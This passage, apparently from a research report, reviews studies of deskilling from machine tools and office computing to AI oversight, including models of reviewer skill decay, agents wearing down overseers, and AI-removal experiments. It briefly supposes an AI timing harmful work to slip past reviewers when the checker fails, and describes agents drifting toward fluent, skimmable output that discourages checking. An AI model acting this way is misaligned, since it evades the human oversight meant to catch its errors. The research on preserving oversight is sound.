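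The results for individual problems were less consistent. For the wrong dimensions, people who programmed tended to suspect the program first, so their experience did affect where they looked. For the broken drill, nearly everyone blamed a mechanical fault, usually metal chips clogging the hole. Yet Martin and Beach had based the problem on a real case in which a beginner had left out a command, a mistake that would have broken the drill. Only two people suggested a programming error, both operators who had taken a programming class. Long experience may have led the others to suspect the causes they met most often.

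Offering more explanations wasn't always a sign of skill either. All the operators and beginning programmers suggested alternative explanations for the broken drill, compared with 57% of the engineers and 89% of the experienced programmers. Martin and Beach suspected that some of this flexibility was uncertainty. They also devised their measures after seeing the interviews, and the problems had no single correct answer to score people against. A test of AI overseers would be better if it used faults the testers had planted, so that they knew the correct answers.

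Another limit of the study bears on missed formation. All 20 machinists who programmed had first learned to set up conventional machines. Their traditional skill, which they evidently still had, helped them with the new machines. Martin and Beach said researchers still needed to find out whether a beginner could acquire the same skill on computer-controlled machines alone. Similarly, if veteran evaluators do well with an AI grader, we still won't know whether people hired after it arrived can acquire the same skill by working only with the grader.

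### Clerical work on computers

By the early 1980s the argument had moved to office work. Supporters of the thesis expected computers to produce a workforce shaped like a pyramid, in which a few specialists designed the work and many clerks typed in data. Their opponents expected a diamond, with few clerks at the bottom and many professionals and middle managers above them, because they thought computers would take over the drudgery.

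Attewell and Rule (1984), in *Computing and Organizations*, found evidence of both deskilling and upgrading. Many case studies described clerical jobs that had lost their thinking tasks, though some described the opposite. Most case studies of the mix of occupations reported upgrading. Attewell's study of the insurance industry found both within occupations that were being computerised, though upgrading was more common. Attewell and Rule thought nobody had yet produced a persuasive overall account, and they wanted researchers to survey representative samples of organisations to find out how often each result occurred and under what conditions.

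Three years later, *The Deskilling Controversy* (Attewell, 1987) criticized the deskilling thesis more bluntly, using clerical computing to expose weaknesses in the methods behind it. *Computer Rationalization and the Transformation of Work*, which examined four cases in the insurance industry, found that companies could choose whether to use computers to divide work more finely or to combine tasks and let lower-level employees make decisions. Some tried a mix of both.

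*Are Skill Requirements Rising?* (Cappelli, 1993) tracked skill requirements within job titles, using data on production jobs in 93 manufacturing plants from 1978 to 1986 and on clerical jobs in 211 firms from 1978 to 1988. Most production jobs came to require significantly more skill, and this contributed more to the overall rise than any shift towards the more skilled jobs. Clerical jobs split about evenly between those that came to require more skill and those that came to require less. The production findings count against Braverman, whose argument began with factory work, but the clerical findings don't support the expectation that computers would improve office jobs generally.

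The answer can also depend on the period studied. *New Technology, Job Content, and Worker Alienation* examined the American communications industry, which was highly automated and had begun to face more competition. Jobs there gained skill between 1950 and 1980, but then a deskilling trend began, which a study ending in 1980 would have missed. AI tools change much faster than telephone exchanges did, so a study of evaluators in the first year of a grading tool could easily go out of date.

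### A century of occupations and wages

The longest view comes from census figures. Adler used them to show how the American workforce had changed over the twentieth century.

| Share of US workers | 1900 | 1970 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers and farm labourers | 38% | 3% | 4% |
| Factory operatives and other labourers | 26% | 23% | 12% |
| Craft workers and foremen | 11% | 14% | 12% |
| Clerical workers | 3% | 18% | 16% |
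| Professional and technical workers | 4% | 14% | 16% |
| Managers and proprietors | 6% | 8% | 11% |

The decline in labouring jobs and the growth in professional ones make it hard to argue that the economy lost skill overall. Braverman had anticipated this argument. He objected that occupational tables leave out what farmers and farm labourers learn from experience, classify factory operatives as semi-skilled merely because they work with machinery, and combine working-class and middle-class jobs. He also thought that craft jobs had become less skilled without being reclassified in the tables.

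Adler grants that each of these objections has some truth. The last one is about the content of jobs, so Adler can't answer it with a table of the mix of jobs, and also points to studies that used separate ratings of what occupations demand. Almost all of them found a modest rise in skill, and none found an overall fall. More schooling also kept raising pay even as far more people finished school, which would be surprising if employers had no use for it.

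Evidence from West Germany supports Adler on content. Spitz-Oener (2006) found that occupations required more complex skills than in 1979, especially those that had computerised quickly. These changes within occupations accounted for about 36% of the rise in workers' education. The increase seems to have been slow, though. A 2020 review by Handel, covering the United States and other rich countries, found gradual trends and no consistent evidence that they had accelerated markedly since 1980.

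Even so, one large group lost out. Kunst (2020), in *Deskilling among Manufacturing Production Workers*, used wage and employment records from more than 160 countries to compare three groups in manufacturing: craft workers, other production workers and white-collar staff. In a textile mill, for example, the craft workers include the loom fixer, who sets up and repairs the looms, while the other production workers include the weaver, who watches the looms and reports faults.

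In the 86 countries that Kunst could follow throughout, craft workers earned about 37% more than other production workers in the 1950s but only about 9% more in the 2000s. Across 44 countries, the average number of craft workers per other production worker also fell, from 4.9 in the first year with data (typically in the mid-1970s) to 1.4 in the last (typically around 2009). If craft workers had become more plentiful, their pay might have fallen, but their share of jobs should have grown. Since both fell, Kunst infers that employers' demand for their skills declined.

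The usual comparison between blue-collar and white-collar workers hides this loss, because the growing white-collar share makes it look as if skill had risen. Craft workers' share of manufacturing jobs fell by about four percentage points per decade, while the shares of other production workers and white-collar staff each rose by about two. Kunst found little evidence that the other production workers gained marketable skills comparable to those craft workers had once had.

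Kunst's wage data measure how much employers value a skill, not how well people can do the work. Weaker unions could also have reduced craft workers' pay, but they wouldn't easily explain why those workers' share of jobs fell too, or why the decline appeared in rich, middle-income and poor countries alike.

Boustan and her co-authors returned to machine tools to isolate the effect of computer control. They had no record of how many computer-controlled machines each American industry had bought, so they estimated each industry's exposure to them. They took the mix of tools that each of seven metalworking industries used in 1958 and weighted each kind of tool by the share of Japanese, German and Italian exports of it that had switched to computer control. If half of an industry's tools were lathes and half were grinding machines, and 90% of lathe exports but 30% of grinding-machine exports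 had switched, its exposure would be 60%. Because foreign toolmakers responded mainly to their own markets, the measure should not simply reflect which American industries were already changing.

Boustan and colleagues report that a ten-point rise in exposure, about the gap between aircraft and car manufacturing in 1990, was associated with 25% higher employment. The number of workers with college degrees rose by 86%, while the number with only a high school diploma fell by 7% and the number without a diploma fell by 8%. Workers without a diploma also earned about 6% less. Jobs involving routine tasks declined, and jobs involving abstract tasks grew.

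This fits a version of relocation in which the industry gained people who could install, program and repair the machines while less-educated workers lost out. Some workers in the affected industries went back to school, so part of the adjustment may have come from existing workers learning new skills. Unions also seem to have made a difference, since the unionised workforce in exposed industries grew while the non-union workforce shrank. The estimates come from only seven industries, and a degree is a rough measure of skill, since a new graduate who can program a lathe may know far less about cutting metal than the machinist who left.

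### Mistakes to avoid in studies of AI overseers

A study can exaggerate deskilling if its baseline is a job that nobody had. Scott notes that in some plants, planners had already taken over part of the machinists' decision-making before numerical control arrived. A study that compared the new machinists with craftsmen who planned everything would wrongly attribute that earlier loss to the machine. It would be just as misleading to compare evaluators who use AI summaries with imaginary predecessors who read every transcript to the end. Researchers need to record what evaluators do, and how many errors they catch, before the tool arrives.

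Adler and Borys (1994), in *A Portrait of the Relationship between Mechanization and Work*, warn that an occupation's prestige may influence official ratings of the skill it needs. They compared American manufacturing industries in 1980 and found that the more mechanised ones demanded more of some abilities and less of others. When they weighted each ability by the pay it brought, after allowing for other influences on pay, they found a slight overall gain. That method is reasonable for 20 million workers in thousands of kinds of job, but with 30 evaluators it would be much better to find out which errors they miss.

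Job titles can hide a change in either direction. Kunst cites earlier research on American printing, where machines driven by punched tape greatly simplified typesetting but typesetters kept their job titles. *The upgrading and downgrading of occupations* argues that much of the apparent decline in clerical work came from shifting boundaries between occupations. It concludes from a close study of clerks in the US federal government that their history fits a redefinition of status better than a loss of skill.

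Promotions could produce the same illusion in a review team. Suppose three of ten raters each catch 90% of errors and the other seven each catch 60%, for an average of 69%. If the company promotes the best three to "evaluation lead", the average for the remaining raters falls to 60%, although everyone is as good as before. A study should therefore follow the same people and tasks over time, whatever the company calls them.

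Studying only workers who stay in their jobs creates a different bias. Adler and Borys discuss a 1969 study of 2,662 American jobs, in which 228 workers had kept the same job for five years while their machines changed. Their jobs had come to require more skill. But employers may be more likely to replace a worker when a new machine makes the job easier than when it makes the job harder, so jobs that lost skill could have dropped out of the sample. A study that tests only the reviewers still employed two years after an AI tool arrives could have the same bias.

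That 1969 study was also the only one in a large review of the field that measured technology. The others tracked skill over time, so readers had to assume that machines had caused the changes. Recording which AI tool each overseer used, for which steps and how often, would help because two reviewers on the same team may rely on AI very differently.

Finally, researchers need to break averages down by group. Kunst found the craft workers' loss only by separating them from other factory workers. Researchers studying an AI company might likewise report newcomers separately from veterans, and raters separately from the people who write the grading standard. They would also have to test the same people more than once. Martin and Beach gave machinists real problems to solve, but only once, so they could not tell whether any of the machinists had previously been better at solving them.

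## Why lost practice might weaken checking, and when an organisation would allow it

People might get worse at judging a task once a machine does it for them. The usual explanation comes from industrial plants where a computer controls the process and a human operator watches. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, including the rare emergency. But the operator no longer does the routine work that used to prepare them for one.

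### How operators of automated plants lose skill

An experienced operator can change a plant's settings with a few well-judged moves, and the process settles quickly at its new level, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored the plant for a long time may have become a beginner again. In an emergency, such an operator can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Emergencies also require more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

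The ability to diagnose faults is vulnerable too. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. The need to learn through use is a particular problem for newcomers. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have the same skills. Those later operators would have failed to develop the skills rather than lost them.

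Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over lacks this knowledge, however skilled they are. A programmer is in a similar position if an AI fails at step 400 and they haven't looked at its work before then. Given time to read the first 399 steps, they might find the fault as well as ever.

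After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for a rare event. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also thought the task itself was in some way impossible. Managers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether its decisions are acceptable. An AI company does much the same if it buys an automated grader because the grader is more accurate than its human raters, then has those raters approve the grades.

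Not all of this applies to AI oversight. Plant operators may have minutes or seconds to act, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't short of time. An evaluator testing a model before release usually has longer, so slow reactions matter less for this work than forgetting what cheating looks like.

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Failing that, they could practise on simulators. But no simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators should learn general strategies for solving problems as well as responses to known faults. Operators who handle frequent alarms get plenty of practice anyway. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, even though they seem to need people least.

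### How fast unused skills fade

Bainbridge did not estimate how quickly people lose skills, but *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, did so for skills that involve physical movement. People who stopped using a skill lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. If reviewing is similar, a reviewer who is out of practice could miss more errors while working at nearly the old pace, and a manager who tracked only output would see little wrong.

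Reviewing may not be similar to the tasks in the meta-analysis. The dissertation behind it, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), excluded tasks such as reciting a procedure or answering a multiple-choice test, and would also have excluded judging a transcript. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports an older meta-analysis, from 1998, in which Arthur and colleagues found that unused skills faded faster in cognitive and accuracy-based tasks than in physical ones. That gives some reason to expect reviewing skill to decay faster.

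But reviewers with an AI tool rarely stop reviewing altogether. The 2025 meta-analysis identified occasional chances to perform a task as one factor that might change how fast the skill fades. A reviewer who still reads one transcript in twenty may therefore lose less than these figures suggest. The figures also describe the loss of what people gained in training, so they may not be a good guide to someone with ten years' experience.

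### When a better checker makes skill less worth keeping

Bainbridge described a problem that designers had overlooked. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, show that an organisation might foresee the loss of skill and still allow it.

In their model, reviewers look for one specified kind of error. They have some basic evidence that anyone could use, their own trained skill K, and an automated checker with precision G. These combine to determine sensitivity, or d′. In the units of Gan and Gan's numerical example,

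d′² = 0.25 + K + G/4

The last term disappears when the checker fails. The example fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%, so z(hits) = d′ − 1.645 gives the share of errors found.

Suppose training raises K from 1 to 2. Without a checker, the share of errors that reviewers find rises from 30% to 44%. With a weak checker (G = 9), it rises from 59% to 68%. With a strong checker (G = 64), it is already over 99%, and training adds less than 0.2 percentage points.

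For the argument to work, a more precise checker must reduce the number of extra errors that one more unit of skill would catch. In the model, this condition always holds if the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. Under a stricter limit on false alarms, skill and checking reinforce each other over some range, because reviewers have too little evidence to justify an alarm and more evidence from either source brings them closer to the threshold. Even then, the condition holds if the checker and the basic evidence alone would reveal at least half of the errors.

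Skill also changes over time:

K next period = q × K now + new skill from practice and training

In the example, q is 0.85, so 15% of skill disappears each period unless the organisation replaces it. Practice is expensive because people do work that the AI could do faster. The organisation knows that skill fades and that the checker will be unavailable 20% of the time in the long run. It also bears all the harm from missed errors. It chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total expected cost.

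Gan and Gan compare three such organisations after a long period in which the checker has worked without interruption.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least precise (G = 9) | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate (G = 25) | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
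| Most precise (G = 64) | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker finds almost all errors until the checker fails. The organisation then finds 21.5%, not much more than the 12.6% that people without the relevant training would find. It starts to rebuild immediately and nearly catches up after ten periods.

The organisation's choice is sound by its own standard. Over the long run, it misses only 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the least precise checker. It does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. An organisation that doesn't bear all the harm from its errors keeps even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm finds 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

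All these percentages come from assumptions, not observations of real teams. Gan and Gan describe the parameters as "illustrative, not estimated", and different costs or rates of loss would give different results. They also assume that skill fades without practice or training, so the example can't be evidence that it does. In the example, the organisation notices at once when the checker fails, and its reviewers never defer to a working checker when they should disagree, but real reviewers may do worse on both counts.

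### Preparing for the day the checker fails

A company could promise to retrain its reviewers if the checker fails, but it would still need skilled reviewers until the training takes effect. In a separate calculation, Gan and Gan suppose that reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period, that new training starts to help four periods after the failure, and that the company needs a skill level of at least 1 throughout.

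If it starts at exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the new training counts. To still have 1 after three periods of loss, it must start with

1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

It therefore needs a reserve of about 37% above the minimum. At the 15% rate of loss in the earlier example, it would need 63% for the same wait. The reserve can be smaller if checking by hand restores skill quickly, or if trainees are about to finish.

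Gan and Gan chose the 10% rate to keep the arithmetic simple. For accuracy in physical skills, people lose half their gains in 6.5 months, which is roughly 10% a month if they lose the same proportion each month. The 10% rate is therefore plausible for a period of one month, but evidence from physical skills doesn't establish it for people who read transcripts.

Reviewers can also find more errors immediately by lowering their criterion for flagging items. If the organisation with the best checker accepts a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, it finds 50.6% of errors when the checker first fails, up from 21.5%, although its reviewers are no more skilled. Among 1,000 sound items, they wrongly flag 200 instead of 50, and somebody has to deal with the extra 150. This may be worthwhile during a short failure, but not if the people who handle the flags are already overloaded.

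An organisation could also postpone decisions, suspend the service or keep a second checker that works independently of the first. In some cases it would then need no reserve of human skill. This is a form of relocation, and it works only if the alternative is available when the first checker fails. Two AI checkers that rely on the same mistaken reference material, for example, could miss the same errors.

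An organisation could also set a minimum standard, such as finding at least half of all errors even when the checker fails. In the example, this adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers, because the organisations using them already meet the standard, but it adds about 15% with the strongest. The standard makes most sense when errors are likely to coincide with checker failures. For example, an AI trying to get harmful work past its reviewers would do best to act just after the checker failed, when the organisation with the strongest checker misses 78.5% of errors. That organisation's long-run average miss rate of 8.8% would then greatly understate the risk.

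### How AI agents might wear down their overseers

Gan and Gan's organisation neglects human skill because maintaining it costs more. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They put more of the blame on how developers design AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little direction) and how companies use them.

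People who oversee an agent also have their own work to finish. The agent keeps asking for permission and produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them. Users often approve requests without paying close attention, or take shortcuts such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. They spend less time looking for evidence and considering alternatives, so they become worse at both. People who are new to a task may never learn to do it well enough to step in.

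This argument combines a lasting loss of skill with inattention, which rest or a lighter workload might cure. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite is about people who trusted an AI too much or paid too little attention during a task.

They also describe how careless approval could make the agents worse. Suppose a tired user approves a plan because its explanation is fluent. The developer treats the approval as a sign of success and uses it in training. The next version of the agent then produces more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim. These discourage careful checking, so the user approves even more carelessly, and the developer trains on those approvals too. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer rewards approval and approval is no longer a good sign that the work is correct.

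Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop and do not measure it in a real system. It depends on developers training on users' approvals without checking them against something more reliable. They note that developers are also moving towards training on feedback from AI. That would weaken this loop, although an AI judge could also favour fluent explanations.

Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a long plan. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt in time. They also cite users' own reports of declining attention and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI.

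The reply about agents' actions is reasonable, but the evidence of harm is weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) notes that the essay study had only 54 participants and that a published critique found problems with its analysis. It also cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Generative AI might be different because it produces the reasoning as well as the calculation, but the paper treats that as an open question.

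Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust an AI too much. A better interface also can't help someone who has been approving requests for too many hours.

The last objection is that AI will become so well aligned with human wishes that oversight is unnecessary. One reply is that nobody has yet demonstrated such alignment, and current laws still require oversight. Another is that training on people's preferences is unlikely to produce it, because people often prefer fluent and agreeable answers that make them less sceptical.

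### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of safeguards, some for the companies that build agents and others for the organisations that use them.

| Aim | Examples |
|---|---|
| Make people think at important moments | Overseers record their own decision before seeing the AI's |
| Save attention for decisions that need it | Limit what the agent may do alone; group related actions into one review |
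| Detect poor oversight | Plant seeded errors; track whether reviews get faster while approval rates stay the same |
| Maintain skill | Have people regularly do the task without AI |
| Reduce fatigue | Enforce breaks; rotate people between tasks |
| Give people reasons to check | Remove output targets; choose reviewers who don't benefit from approval |

Their paper tests none of these. It identifies two further ideas as new: tracking whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's style changes as its overseer tires. Most of the others come from earlier research in different settings. For example, Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that making people think before they accept AI advice can reduce overreliance, although users may like such systems less. The proposal to rotate tasks draws on a 1996 study of how people monitor automated systems.

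Training people to be sceptical has been less successful. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review that found neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, even in experts.

A safeguard can also improve today's decisions without preserving skill. For example, asking reviewers to pause before they approve might help them catch a mistake but not maintain their ability to work without AI. Seeding errors for reviewers to find can reveal a decline in skill, but prevents one only if the organisation responds with practice or retraining. Regular work without AI addresses lost practice most directly, and is close to what Bainbridge recommended in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues call for researchers to evaluate safeguards of this kind with AI agents.

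Some safeguards also have drawbacks for the overseers. Tracking how long people spend on each review is a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the data to judge reviewers' performance. Reviewers who know the company is timing them might leave each case open for longer.

### Checking AI output as a skill

Working with AI could also create skills or make existing ones more valuable. Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, divide this work into giving the AI its input, evaluating its output and editing the result. People can get better at each of these tasks, provided that the system doesn't do all the work.

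If a tool selects a transcript, asks an AI whether it contains cheating and shows a clear answer that needs no editing, an expert has little opportunity to do better than a novice. Crowston and Bolici would expect a "levelling effect", in which the tool narrows the gap between experts and novices. If reviewers instead write their own questions and assess and correct doubtful answers, experts might gain more than novices, which Crowston and Bolici call a "multiplier effect". AI might also make the work faster without changing how much skill matters.

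Crowston and Bolici compared the model with twelve studies of AI at work. They classified seven as deskilling, four as maintaining the value of skill and one as upskilling. These counts partly depend on which studies they chose. An earlier version, *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, covered seven studies and classified five as deskilling, one of them tentatively.

In one of the deskilling cases, novice and less skilled customer-service agents became 34% more productive with AI, while the most skilled gained very little. Here "deskilling" means the job requires less skill, not that the experts got worse. Crowston and Bolici leave open whether novices who use such a system learn to do the task alone.

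They found no study in which skill at prompting gave experienced workers an advantage, but several in which skill at evaluation did. In one, an AI suggested billing codes for medical records, and experienced coders gained more than inexperienced ones because they could rule out wrong suggestions faster. This is encouraging for oversight, which consists largely of evaluation. However, the study measured how productively the coders worked with the tool, not whether using it had made them better at the job.

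In the one upskilling case, an AI made the first calls to potential credit-card customers and passed the interested ones to human sales agents. The best agents were then 2.8 times as likely to make a sale as the weakest, partly because they could answer questions that their training hadn't covered. The AI had taken over the routine work, so skill mattered more in the work that remained. But Crowston and Bolici ask how new workers will learn to handle unusual cases if AI handles all the common ones, which is essentially Bainbridge's concern about later generations of operators.

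### Where these accounts disagree

A major disagreement is whether working with AI counts as practice. In Gan and Gan's model, people maintain their skill only through training or through work the organisation withholds from the AI. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing agents weakens skill. But Crowston and Bolici allow that people can develop skill by evaluating and editing AI output. If so, a reviewer's skill may not shrink even when the AI does most of the routine work.

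Bainbridge's account suggests that whether AI assistance deskills reviewers depends on feedback. Reviewers can learn from a case if they investigate the AI's warning and later find out whether it was right. If they just click "agree" and never hear about the case again, they get very little practice, however many cases they clear.

Gan and Gan also assume that human skill and the checker supply separate evidence that adds up. But skilled people may get more out of the checker than novices do, as the medical coders seemed to. A better checker could then make skill more valuable, giving the organisation a reason to invest in that skill. Gan and Gan acknowledge this possibility. In other economic models, by Singh and colleagues and by Bauer, human skill is useful only when the AI fails. Under that assumption, better performance from a working checker is not by itself a reason to keep less skill.

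The accounts may also be about different skills. A reviewer can become excellent at spotting which of an AI's warnings are false and still be poor at finding errors without warnings. Crowston and Bolici could then be right about the reviewer's value while the AI works, and Gan and Gan could be right about what happens when it fails.

The remedies also differ. If companies lose skill through bad design, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, better tools and working practices should help. Warning the managers in Gan and Gan's model would change nothing, because they already expect the loss and have decided that preventing it costs too much. They would keep more skill only if someone required it, made it cheaper to maintain, or made the company pay for harm whose cost now falls on others.

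## Experiments that give people AI and then take it away

Researchers can directly test whether people learn from work they do with AI by randomly assigning some people to do a task with AI and others to do it without, then testing everyone without AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, for instance by being less confident.

Scores usually fall when people lose access to the AI, but that drop alone is weak evidence of deskilling. Someone who gets 20 sums right with a calculator and 12 without it hasn't necessarily become worse at arithmetic. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) calls this difference the "tool-removal cost" and separates it from the effect of earlier practice on later unaided work. To measure that effect, researchers have to compare people who used AI with people who spent the same time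 on something else.

### Programmers learning a new library

In the experiment closest to AI oversight, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. Half also had an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that would write the whole solution if asked. All 52 programmers then took a quiz without AI.

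The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect size was 0.74, measured by Cohen's d, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the average AI user scored below about 77% of the people who worked without AI. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

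Shen and Tamkin chose the quiz questions to test the skills people need to supervise AI. The quiz asked people to find errors in code, work out what code does and explain concepts, but not to write code. The gap between the groups was largest on finding errors, the skill a code reviewer most needs. A likely reason is that the typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, while the typical AI user ran into only one. But the researchers had not planned this breakdown, and 26 people per group is a small sample for comparing types of question.

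They also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
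| Asked a little at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. But they chose how to use AI, so the people who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers. The bottom row is worrying for oversight because the four people in it used AI to check work and learned the least, though such a small group is only weak evidence.

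The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but doubts that they learn less overall. If AI users learn 75% as much from each task, they can make up the difference by doing a third more tasks. Shen and Tamkin couldn't test this because all their participants did the same two tasks. But the speed gain they saw would not have been enough. The people who had the AI write everything took 19.5 minutes, compared with about 23 for the group without AI, so they could have done only about 18% more tasks in the same time. Goedecke also points out that many AI users retyped the AI's code, which slowed them down without improving their scores, and that GPT-4o was already an old model. A newer model would probably save more time, but it would also leave people fewer errors to fix.

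Overseers who are tested without AI may use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it, and in the second about 25% did so despite strict warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, with or without an assistant based on GPT-5. The researchers had given the assistant the answers, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem. The session took about 13 minutes.

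| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved alone, after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved alone, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |
| Cohen's d for problems solved | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.42 |

The first experiment had a serious flaw. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a person with the AI could pass that test without knowing any arithmetic. The rule and a simple attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group (26%) and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%), so the remaining comparison group was probably better at fractions to begin with than the remaining AI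 group.

In the second experiment, everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped people who solved none of them. This time they excluded similar shares of both groups, about 12% and 13%. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked solutions that disappeared before the final problems, in case the sudden change of screen had itself hurt performance. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with the average AI user doing worse than about 58% of the comparison group (d = −0.20). The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. This experiment gives a fairer estimate for fraction problems than the first.

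The reading experiment also screened participants with a question they answered before the AI appeared. Participants then answered five questions with or without AI, followed by three alone. The group that had been given AI scored 13 points lower on those last three. So the harm isn't limited to arithmetic, though the sample was much smaller.

Liu and colleagues emphasise that people gave up more readily. In both fraction experiments, skipped problems accounted for about half of the gap and wrong answers for the other half. People may have been able to solve some of the problems they skipped, especially since their pay didn't depend on the answers. The researchers suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder, but they didn't test this explanation. *When AI performs, what remains?*, a 2026 review, also cautions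 that a drop in performance just after AI is taken away may reflect motivation or adjustment to the new conditions.

An overseer who gives up could do as much damage as one who lacks skill. A reviewer used to instant summaries might stop reading a 40-page transcript halfway through and miss an error on page 30 that they would have recognised. More time or a reward for thoroughness might be enough to prevent that.

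In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group reported that they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group's 77%. But the people who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%. An assistant they didn't use can't have improved their fractions, so they were probably better at the task already, even though the easy problems at the start showed no clear difference between the groups. The same kind of self-selection could explain why the people who asked for hints did well, so their result doesn't show that hints are harmless.

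### Puzzles with a price on help

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to change how often people asked for help by deducting points for it. Participants had to put six objects in order using five clues, and they saw the correct answer after each puzzle. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. One group had no help. The other two could ask a simulated AI for the correct position of one object, which lost them 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. A solved puzzle earned one point.

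The analysis covered 124 adults. People with cheap help made an average of 6.7 requests, compared with 3.3 for those with expensive help. The main measure was how many objects people placed correctly per minute, which rose between the first and last phases by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the expensive-help group and 1.32 in the cheap-help group. This order is what one would expect if help displaces learning. However, neither the difference in requests nor the difference in improvement between the cheap-help and no-help groups is statistically significant at the 5% level. One reason may be that 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did.

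All three groups were about equally accurate in the final phase, but the people who'd had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI. If reviewing worked like this, a team whose AI failed might still find as many errors as before, provided nobody rushed it.

Wu and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how much each person's ability had changed. People who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more, though the estimated effect was small and only just distinguishable from zero. The number of requests did not predict improvement. One extra minute of independent work out of the 20 was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers. As with the hints in Liu and colleagues' experiment, people decided for themselves how long to think, so the result doesn't show that thinking longer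 caused the improvement. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports the same association in two other controlled studies, but it can't show that staying mentally involved caused the better results either.

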